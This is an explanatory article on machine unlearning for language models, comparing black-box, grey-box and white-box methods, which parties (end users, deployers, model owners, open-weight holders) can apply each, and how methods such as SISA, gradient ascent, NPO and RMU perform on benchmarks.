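# Black-box and white-box unlearning: who can apply each method, and what each achieves

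## What unlearning is, and three meanings of black-box and white-box

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained machine-learning model stop producing or containing chosen information, such as one person's address, the text of a novel, or laboratory knowledge useful for making a weapon. Some techniques change the model itself, while others change only its inputs or outputs. Researchers first studied the problem in classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, but much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

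A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

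$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The prompt is the text the model starts from, which includes the user's question and any instructions a business has placed before it. Businesses usually reach a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt to the developer's servers and get text back. Some APIs also return token probabilities, but the weights stay on the servers.

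Deleting a document from the training data does not change a model that has already trained on it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the document's wording becomes slightly more probable, and those adjustments remain after the file is deleted. An engineer can't easily subtract them later. With many popular algorithms, as Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, every training example potentially affects every weight, and each later adjustment starts from weights that the document has already shifted. Facts also rarely appear in only one document. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of Joe Biden's presidency, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages, so even listing what to delete is hard.

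Privacy law was the first reason to try anyway. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still open to debate. Copyright holders have a similar interest. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and developers would like to remove outdated facts without retraining.

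Liu sorts these motives into two groups. In access revocation, someone withdraws data and may want proof that it is gone. In model correction, a developer wants better behaviour and can accept evidence that the result is good enough. So a method that works well for model correction may be useless for access revocation.

### A strong and a weak definition

The usual standard of success is the retrained reference: a model trained again from the start without the unwanted material. Write $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the forget set (the examples to unlearn), $D_r$ for all the rest, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) gave the exact definition for a single data point, and it extends to a whole forget set:

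$$U(A(D),D,D_f)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D_r)$$

The sign in the middle means "equal in distribution". Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model would therefore settle little. The equation holds when, over many runs, unlearning yields each possible set of weights exactly as often as retraining does. A looser version, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, state for classical unlearning, tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$:

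$$\mathrm{Dis}\big(\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)]\;\|\;\Pr[A(D_r)]\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Dis is some measure of the distance between two probability distributions over weights.

Baumhauer and colleagues show why the definition needs to refer to probability. An earlier definition required only a model that "could have been obtained" without looking at the deleted data. Any set of weights meets that requirement, because somebody could in principle have guessed it.

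Retraining trivially meets the strong definition, but it requires the whole training set and about as much compute as the original training, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large language model. Most unlearning research aims to approximate the result of retraining at a lower cost.

Baumhauer and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition, on the ground that nobody understands well enough how a neural network stores what it has learned. It compares outputs and ignores weights. With $f_\theta(X)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on a randomly drawn input $X$, the condition becomes:

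$$f_{U(A(D),D,D_f)}(X)\;\overset{d}{=}\;f_{A(D_r)}(X)$$

Any procedure that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, but the reverse is not true. In their counterexample, a company trains a second model without the data it was supposed to delete, keeps the first, and uses the second to answer every query. The outputs are exactly right even though the company has deleted nothing. They conclude that the weak definition is suitable only for people acting in good faith.

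Even matching outputs alone is hard. The same team trained 100 image classifiers on ten categories of picture and another 100 with the aeroplanes left out. They applied an unlearning step to the first hundred, then trained a further classifier to tell the two groups apart by their logits, scored from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). When the unlearning step cut off the "aeroplane" output, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.609 on aeroplane pictures. A more careful correction of the logits lowered the score to 0.146, which made the unlearned models much harder to distinguish from those trained without aeroplanes, but still not indistinguishable.

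Now take a method that never touches the weights, such as an instruction in the prompt to feign ignorance of some topic. Ren and colleagues write the resulting output distribution as

$$p_u=P_\theta(y\mid x,x_0)$$

where $x$ is the user's input, $y$ the answer and $x_0$ the added text. The weights $\theta$ are the same before and after. Their distribution is therefore still that of models trained on everything, and it could equal the distribution of retrained models only if the forget set had made no difference to training in the first place. So a method of this kind cannot meet the strong definition, however good the prompt. It can in principle meet the weak one, if $x_0$ pushes the answers close enough to those of a retrained model. Whether any real prompt manages that is a matter for experiment.

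### Removal and suppression

The two definitions correspond roughly to the distinction between removal and suppression, which matters more in practice. Removal means that nobody can recover the information from the weights. Suppression means that the information no longer appears in the outputs, though it may still be in the weights. Ren and colleagues observe that removal requires changing the weights, because the learned information is stored there.

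However, changing a model's weights does not guarantee removal. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about them. They then trained the models further to answer "I don't know" to questions about selected people. The models could still complete those people's biographies from the opening words, with scores that never fell below 98%. The further training had changed the weights, but it suppressed the information rather than removing it. Ren and colleagues also report growing evidence that many methods designed for removal behave like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, states that the field cannot currently certify that any deployed method has achieved true removal.

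Conversely, Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect "removal", by which they mean taking away the influence of particular training data, may leave a model's output unchanged. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records. A user who enters the patient's age, address and other public details may still get a correct guess about the patient's health, because the model was trained on data from many similar people. Similarly, a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something very like him from what remains. Feng and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using a retrained model as the reference for generative models, and instead to measure how often the unwanted content appears over a wide range of prompts. That seems right for hazardous knowledge, where the worry is what a stranger can get the model to produce. It fits a deletion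 request less well, since the person making it may care about the stored data whatever the outputs look like.

### Three uses of the same two words

Papers on unlearning describe methods and attacks as "black-box" or "white-box", and they mean at least three different things by it.

"Black-box" and "white-box" most commonly describe the access that the person carrying out the unlearning needs. A black-box method needs only the ability to send inputs and read text back, while a white-box method involves reading and changing the weights. Grey-box methods fall between the two and also require the model's logits. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context unlearning as a technique for black-box models. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) introduced this technique, which places worked examples in the prompt to steer the answers and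 leaves the weights unchanged.

Security researchers use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the access of an adversary, meaning anyone who tries to recover the unlearned information. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, recommends that every paper state whether the adversary can download the weights or can only query an API. This access doesn't depend on how the unlearning was done. For example, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies unlearn hazardous knowledge before serving a model through an API. The company uses a white-box method, but the adversary it expects has only black-box access. If the weights later leak, the adversary gains white-box access.

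A third use of the terms applies only to methods that change weights, and it conflicts with the first. Krishnan and colleagues call a method black-box if it updates the weights by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves a chosen score. The network is opaque in the sense that the engineer need not know what any particular weight does. They call a method white-box only if it first locates the components that hold the target information and then neutralises them.

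| Method | Access the operator needs | Label in the scheme of Krishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or examples in the prompt | Black-box | Outside the scheme |
| Correcting the logits from outside | Grey-box | Outside the scheme |
| Gradient descent on the weights in general | White-box | Black-box |
| Gradient descent on a subset of weights picked for the data | White-box | Grey-box |
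| Locating and neutralising particular components | White-box | White-box |

Baumhauer and colleagues add another meaning, calling the strong definition of unlearning white-box and the weak one black-box. From here on, "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" describe the access a method's operator needs. An adversary's access is stated separately where it matters.

### TOFU and WMDP

Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, recur throughout the literature. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Since the authors exist nowhere else, producing a retrained reference model takes little compute, because researchers only have to repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. For each question, the truth ratio divides the average probability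 of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the distributions of truth ratios in the unlearned and retrained models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. "Model utility" combines scores on the retain set (the invented authors to be kept), real authors and general facts. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with 3,668 four-choice questions, according to *TULIP* (2026); an early version had 4,157. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, its makers chose questions on precursors and neighbours of the hazardous material. The aim is to lower accuracy towards 25%, the level of blind guessing, without lowering the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

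A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference, and a difference is harder to detect in the 1% task, which has 40 questions, than in the 10% task, which has 400. Papers can also calculate metrics with the same name differently. *Replay What Matters* (2026) computes model utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores, whereas *TULIP* averages a single measure of word overlap. WMDP doesn't use a retrained model as a reference, so a low score is evidence about how a model answers exam questions but little evidence about what knowledge remains in its weights. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that simple prompts and filters can do very well on several popular unlearning benchmarks without changing the model. The truth ratio depends on token probabilities, so someone whose API returns only text can apply a black-box method but can't compute its forget quality.

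## Who holds which access, and whose conversations a change reaches

Five kinds of party may want a language model to forget something. The model owner is the organisation that trained the model and holds its weights and training data. A deployer is a business that builds a product on a model it reaches through an API. An end user talks to the model through a product. An open-weight holder has downloaded published weights, usually without the training data. A data subject is a person whose information is in the training data, whether or not they have used the model.

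One person or company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI owns the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, a product built on them. An end user who writes a program that calls a model's API becomes a deployer, and one who downloads an open model becomes an open-weight holder.

### What each party can see and change

An end user can read and write the text of a conversation. Some chatbots also save the user's standing instructions or a memory of earlier chats, and add that text to later prompts. The user usually can't see the deployer's system prompt or the token probabilities behind an answer. Talking to the model doesn't change its weights. For each reply, the software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model processes it with the same weights it uses for everyone else.

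A deployer controls what surrounds the model. Its main tool is the system prompt, a block of instructions that its software sends along with whatever the user types. In the sample code in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the customer's program passes Claude Opus 5.5 one message marked "system" and another marked "user", then prints the reply. The deployer can rewrite the system message at any time without asking Anthropic. Since questions and answers pass through its own software, it can also block or replace them. A guardrail is a prompt, filter or router that someone places around a model without changing its weights.

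Whether a deployer can also see token probabilities depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't return log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). It also doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top_p, two settings that affect how the software picks each token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call Claude, but the log-probability field is always empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to the layer. So a deployer planning a grey-box method has to check first that its chosen model returns token probabilities.

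Some providers also sell hosted fine-tuning, which lets a deployer influence a model's weights without receiving them. The deployer uploads example prompts with the answers it wants, and the provider trains a custom version of the model and serves it to that customer. In principle, the examples could teach the model to withhold something. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced such a service on Amazon's cloud platform for one of Anthropic's smaller models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku, along with several of Amazon's own Nova models, but that model is generations older than Opus 5.5.

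OpenAI is closing this route. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it extended this to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer can start a new job. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A deployer that had used fine-tuning to suppress something would then need another way to suppress it in the replacement model.

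An open-weight holder can do much more. With the weights on its own machines it can compute every logit, fine-tune the model, edit individual components and add any prompt or filter. What it usually lacks is the training data. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, give the case of a company that builds a service on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The company doesn't have the text on which Meta trained the model, yet the law may still require it to honour requests to forget. They therefore write the unlearning procedure as

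$$F(D_f,\,A(D))$$

which takes the forget set and the trained model as inputs, and leave out the full training set $D$ that the classical definition includes.

Someone who holds a model's weights but not its training data can still use some unlearning methods. Of the 22 methods that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues compare, seven need only the weights and a forget set. The forget set doesn't have to come from the original training data. Liu and colleagues note that an operator can write synthetic examples of the unwanted knowledge or extract examples from the model itself. But without the training data, the holder can't retrain the model from scratch, and so has no retrained model to compare the result with.

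The model owner has the weights, the logits and the training data, and controls how the model is trained. Some methods require this control because they divide the data into separate portions before training, so that the owner can later retrain only the part of the model that a deletion affects.

A data subject, as such, can't change the model. In the classical account of unlearning, this person makes a request and waits for the provider to act. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *Machine Unlearning*, describe unlearning as a game between an honest service provider and a population of users. The provider, such as a company or hospital, trains a model $M$ on the users' data. Any user $u$ may then revoke access to their own data $d_u$. Within a finite time, the provider must erase that data, replace $M$ with a model $M_{\neg d_u}$ that meets the strong definition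 of unlearning, and convince the user that it has done so. Several users may revoke access in turn, and the provider may process their requests as a batch.

In this game, the provider does all the technical work, and the user can only revoke. "User" here means somebody who gave the provider data, which describes a hospital's patients well but is a poor fit for a language model trained on web pages. A person whose details were on one of those pages may have no account with the model owner and no idea that the page was in the training data, so nobody revokes. The word "honest" also matters because only the provider can see what happened to the weights.

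| Party | Prompts | Filters and routers | Correcting logits | Changing weights | Retraining without the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Own conversations | Own screen only | No | No | No |
| Deployer | Its product | Its product | Only if the API supplies token scores | Only through hosted fine-tuning, where offered | No, apart from its own fine-tuning |
| Open-weight holder | Own copy | Own copy | Own copy | Own copy | Rarely, for lack of the data |
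| Model owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at high cost |
| Data subject with no other role | No | No | No | No | No |

The deployer's exception in the last column applies when the deployer supplied the unwanted information. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues mention a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on its patients' records. The hospital has those records, so it can discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the existing model again without one patient's records. It can't use this method to remove anything the base model learned earlier.

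### Black-box methods are not the user's methods

A model's owner can use white-box methods to change its weights, and can also use every black-box method, including writing prompts. An end user can't use white-box methods on somebody else's model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues observe that production systems such as ChatGPT already contain hidden instructions from the provider.

Feng and colleagues associate each unlearning method with the set of output distributions it can reach, given the available access, data and compute. A model's owner can give it any text that a deployer can, and can also change its weights, so the owner can reach every output distribution that the deployer can. This holds only for the model itself. If a product looks up answers in the deployer's own document store, the model owner can't delete an address from those documents.

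Blanco-Justicia and colleagues have businesses in mind as users of black-box methods, and describe changes to inputs and outputs as especially useful for "products and services wrapping API-based models". They point out that both the company running such a product and its end users have only black-box access to the model, and they expect the company to act when unwanted behaviour appears. Four of the 22 methods they compare need only API access, and they rate the forgetting guarantee of all four as "weak".

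An owner might still choose a prompt or filter for speed. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues recommend these as short-term hot fixes, fine-tuning or local edits to the weights for the medium term, and retraining for the long term, when the owner may have new training data to add anyway. For preventing biased or toxic text, or the reproduction of copyrighted text, they accept any method that corrects the output, but for the right to be forgotten they ask for removal from the weights. An owner facing a privacy complaint could sensibly block the answer on the first day and change the weights later, while a deployer can usually only block the answer.

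### How far a change reaches

Two parties can use the same method and affect very different numbers of people. To see why, split the prompt into its parts. Let $s$ be the deployer's system prompt, $m$ the instructions and memories saved in one user's account, $x$ the rest of that user's conversation, and $\theta_v$ the weights of model version $v$. The model then draws its answer $y$ from

$$P_{\theta_v}(y\mid s,m,x)$$

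A change affects exactly the calls that contain the changed part. A user's edit to $m$ affects that user's later conversations. A change to the deployer's $s$ or a filter on $y$ affects every conversation in one product. When the owner changes $\theta_v$, every later call to that version uses the new weights, whichever product it comes from, and deployers don't have to do anything.

An owner's edit changes only the version it is made to, and providers run many versions side by side. In November 2026, OpenAI's list of models awaiting retirement included two versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, which will accept requests until 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. If an owner releases an edited model under a new name, the old one keeps answering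 as before until its shutdown date. An owner that wants an address gone from its whole service must edit or retire every version that learned it. It must also remove the source page from the next model's training data, or that model may learn the address again.

Deployers have a related problem when a model name they use starts referring to a new model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" always refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved it to a new model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. A deployer that calls this name gets different weights without changing its own code. If it tested its system prompt on the October model, it doesn't know how well the prompt works on the November one.

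None of these changes affects a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The owner of an open model can publish corrected weights, but the old file still works. Publishing the correction as a separate part is no safer. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues discuss one method, EUL, that trains an extra layer for each forgetting request and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who removes the layer gets the old behaviour back.

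### A home address in the training data

Suppose a sports club once put its membership list on the web, and a developer used the page to train a model. The model now gives the correct address when someone asks where Ingrid Solberg lives.

Ingrid opens a chatbot built on this model and tells it never to reveal her address. That may work in her own conversation, but she is worried about a stranger with a different account. When he asks where she lives, the model receives the deployer's system prompt, whatever he has saved in his account, and his question. It doesn't receive her instruction, however she words it. Saving the instruction in the chatbot's memory doesn't help either, because that memory belongs to her account. If she typed out the address to explain what to hide, she has also given the company another copy of it.

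The company that runs the chatbot can do more for Ingrid. It can add an instruction to the system prompt or filter every answer for her address, and either step applies to everyone who uses that product. The filter needs some record of the address to recognise it, and it may miss a paraphrase. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give the example of a model that avoids the word "Paris" but still reveals that a person was born in "the city of light". A filter that looks for Ingrid's street name could let through a description of the yellow house opposite the station. The stranger can also switch to another product built on the same model, or buy API access and write his own system prompt.

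The model owner can deal with both of those detours. A filter on its own servers would cover every product that calls the model through its API. A change to the weights would too, subject to the limits on versions. The owner is also the only party that can search the training data for other pages with Ingrid's address and retrain without them. But it can act only on its own models. If another developer collected the same membership list, she would have to deal with that developer too, and perhaps several others.

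If the owner published the weights, anyone who downloads them controls their own copy. A company that serves its copy to customers can unlearn the address in that copy and protect her from those customers. But the stranger, who has no reason to unlearn anything, can download the original weights and run them at home without a system prompt or filter.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest that end users, model owners and the companies between them should work together more closely. In Ingrid's case, the chatbot company could block the answer at once and pass her request to the model owner, who can change the weights. The suggestion is reasonable, but they did not test it, and it depends on the owner choosing to act or being legally required to.

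### An outdated fact

An accountant's chatbot keeps quoting last year's tax threshold, so she tells it the new figure and asks it to ignore the old one. Like Ingrid's instruction, hers affects only her own conversations. That is enough for her, because those are the only answers she wants to change. The old figure is still in the weights and a stranger can still get it, but neither matters to her. She also reads every answer and will notice if the old figure comes back.

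Information suppressed by a prompt may come back. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite research on models whose prompts conflict with what they memorised in training, and such models don't always follow the prompt. After a failure, the accountant would have to correct the chatbot again. But a single failure in a stranger's conversation is the harm Ingrid wanted to prevent, and she would probably never hear of it.

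If the accountant's whole firm needs the new figure, whoever runs the firm's chatbot can put it in the system prompt. The firm could also use a shared store of corrections. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe MemPrompt, a 2022 system that records cases in which the model misunderstood a user, together with the user's correction. When a similar question arrives, the software adds the old correction to the prompt. They credit the system with giving end users more control, but how far a correction reaches depends on how the deployer sets up the store. The accountant's correction helps only her if each user has a separate store, while a store shared across the firm also passes it to her colleagues, along with any mistake in it.

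### Deleting a chat or a stored memory

Many chatbots let users delete past conversations and clear stored memories. A past conversation is a record on the company's servers, and a stored memory is text that the software copies into later prompts (the $m$ in the formula above). Deleting either one leaves $\theta_v$ unchanged, so it isn't unlearning in the sense used in this literature. Even after Ingrid empties her account, the model will still give her address to the stranger.

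Clearing a chatbot's memory can even undo a suppression. If the accountant's instruction about the tax threshold was stored there, the chatbot may give the old figure again once she clears the memory, because only the instruction stopped the chatbot from giving it.

Deletion is the right remedy for information that the user typed in. If Ingrid had given the chatbot her address while ordering a parcel, deleting the chat and any memory of it would stop the chatbot from repeating the address in her later conversations. In a product built on another company's model, the deployer and the model owner may each keep records, and deleting one set doesn't necessarily delete the other. If a company trains new models on its users' chats, it must erase a chat before training to keep it out of the new model. After that, Ingrid would again have to ask the model owner to remove her address.

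## Changing the model's weights

The owner of the model behind Ingrid's chatbot can be certain of removing her address from the weights by retraining without the club's page, but this takes a great deal of compute. Organising the training so that a later deletion affects only part of the model takes less. Most other white-box methods train the finished model a little further to make the forget set less probable.

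### Retraining one part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) for owners who expect deletion requests. The owner divides the training data into $S$ shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each:

$$M_k=A(D_k),\qquad k=1,\dots,S$$

To answer a query, the software runs all $S$ models and combines their predictions, most simply by majority vote. When somebody asks for the deletion of an example $d_u$ in shard $j$, the owner retrains that shard's model and leaves the others alone, because they never saw the example:

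$$M_j\leftarrow A(D_j\setminus d_u)$$

The owner can save more time by cutting each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time, and saving the weights before each addition. Retraining then restarts from the last weights saved before the deleted example was added. SISA meets the strong definition of unlearning if the reference model is trained on data divided in the same way.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On pictures of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder task, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by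 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced this drop to about 2 points.

The speed-up shrinks because requests rarely all fall in the same shard. Eight requests spread at random across 20 shards affect about 6.7 shards on average. With 39 requests, the average is about 17.3, so the owner retrains nearly everything.

SISA looks like a poor fit for a large language model, although Bourtoule and colleagues didn't test one. With 20 shards, each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the software would have to run all 20 models for every token. Ingrid's address is a favourable case because it appears on a single club page and so affects one shard, whereas a fact repeated across the web would be in all of them. The owner also has to choose SISA before training, so it can't help with a model already trained without it.

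### Gradient ascent and the retain term

Gradient ascent needs only the finished model and a forget set. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes the right answer more probable. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which amounts to lowering

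$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

At each step the software computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight, and moves the weights slightly. These steps are meant to roughly reverse the original training on the forget set.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* analyzes a simple classifier and finds that the gradient stays roughly the same size even for an example the model already gets wrong, so each step moves the model about as far as the previous one. In the paper's experiments on forgetting 5% of TOFU, model utility soon dropped to zero and the answers became gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. This makes sense, because a retrained model makes plausible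 guesses about authors it wasn't trained on, and gibberish doesn't resemble those guesses.

The usual remedy is to add a second term that protects other behaviour:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

The retain term is often the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and combining it with gradient ascent is called gradient difference. Another version penalises the model for moving away from its original output probabilities on the retain set. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the forget and retain terms. The model may still collapse if $\lambda$ is too small, and may forget very little if it is too large. The forget term can also vary. In refusal training, for example, it is the ordinary loss on the answer "I don't know".

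Facts that appear often in the training data seem harder to unlearn this way. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, with ten times as many versions of some as of others. They then used gradient ascent with a retain term to unlearn the answers to questions about people's employers. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the researchers gave the model the opening of a biography and let it continue, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent biographies than on the rare ones. Larger models, up to 210 million weights, also kept more of the biographies while failing the questions. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, capital cities that were rarely mentioned were easier to unlearn than those mentioned often. On this evidence, Ingrid's address should be easier to unlearn than a celebrity's,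 at least if it appeared on only one page.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the forget term with one whose effect fades as the model forgets. It compares the current model with a reference model, here the original model before unlearning:

$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big]$$

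Here $\beta$ is a positive number that the operator chooses. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each item in the forget set as a rejected answer and has no preferred one. Its loss can't fall below zero, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb E_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

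The last part is the gradient used in gradient ascent. NPO multiplies it by a factor that depends on how much the model has already forgotten the example.

Suppose the model initially gives the single token for Ingrid's house number a probability of 0.5, and the operator sets $\beta=1$. When a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to its logit is $1-p$, so gradient ascent pushes the logit down with strength $1-p$.

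| Probability of the token | $r$ | Push from gradient ascent | NPO's factor | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Once the house number has become unlikely, gradient ascent pushes almost twice as hard as it did at the start, while NPO pushes about a twenty-fifth as hard as gradient ascent. The difference matters because unnecessary pushes can damage other knowledge that depends on the same weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for any value of $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. A larger $\beta$ makes the push fade sooner.

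A model trained with NPO still drifts towards collapse if training runs long enough, but NPO's inventors prove that the drift is exponentially slower than with gradient ascent. They also report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of TOFU, while earlier methods struggled to forget 10%.

NPO can reduce the model's utility, though. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, list results for the 1% TOFU task, some of them reused from earlier work. NPO with a retain term had a forget quality of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for gradient difference and 0.007 for gradient ascent. But it lowered model utility by 0.14, while the other two lowered it by about 0.02. The untouched model's forget quality was 0.003, so gradient ascent preserved utility largely by forgetting very little.

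### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and the next layer takes them as input. The operator of RMU picks one layer and changes the weights so that hazardous text produces activations near a meaningless target, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before:

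$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb E_{x\in D_f}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in D_r}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the chosen layer's activation in the changed model, $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the activation in the original, and both terms average over the tokens of the text. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, $c$ sets how far to push the activation along it, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the topic comes up. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so the forget term can't fall below zero.

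Li and colleagues introduced RMU along with the WMDP benchmark, and called an early version CUT. They report that RMU greatly lowered accuracy on WMDP while preserving most of the model's general MMLU score. RMU doesn't need the documents from which the model learned about a topic, because other texts on the topic can serve as the forget set.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they encode, even though wanted and unwanted knowledge may overlap in those activations. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues that the new weights are hard to interpret and that RMU is computationally expensive, because the operator has to compute gradients over both datasets. RMU still takes much less computation than retraining a large model.

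All these methods require the weights. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Gradients | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Only to find and delete the examples | The rest of each affected shard | Ordinary training gradients | Retraining affected shards, plus storage for copies |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | No | On the forget set | Passes over the forget set |
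| Gradient difference | Yes | Yes | On both sets | Passes over both sets |
| NPO | Yes | Optional, but usual | On each set used | As above, plus the original model's probabilities for the forget set |
| RMU | Texts on the topic | Ordinary texts | For a few layers | Passes over both sets, plus the original model's activations |

### A comparison on outdated code

Programming libraries retire old functions and recommend replacements, but a model trained on old code may keep suggesting the old ones. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on this problem in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. Programmers call a retired function a "deprecated API", where "API" refers to part of a code library, not to an online service that gives businesses access to a model.

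The team took 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and collected 65,596 pieces of public code that used the new ones. They cut each piece off just before the new function and had each of three small coding models complete it five times. They kept a piece for a model only if at least one of that model's five completions used the old function. This left between 2,117 and 3,043 forget examples per model, and a similar number held back for testing.

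They then applied each method for five passes over the data. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with three billion weights. The column on unrelated code gives the percentage of completions that used the same function as before.

| Method | Old function appears (%) | New function appears (%) | Unrelated code unchanged (%) | General programming tasks solved (%) |
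|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 33.5 | 19.6 | – | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 3.9 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 35.3 | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 27.4 | 91.6 | 53.0 |
| Training on random wrong answers | 0.03 | 0.07 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
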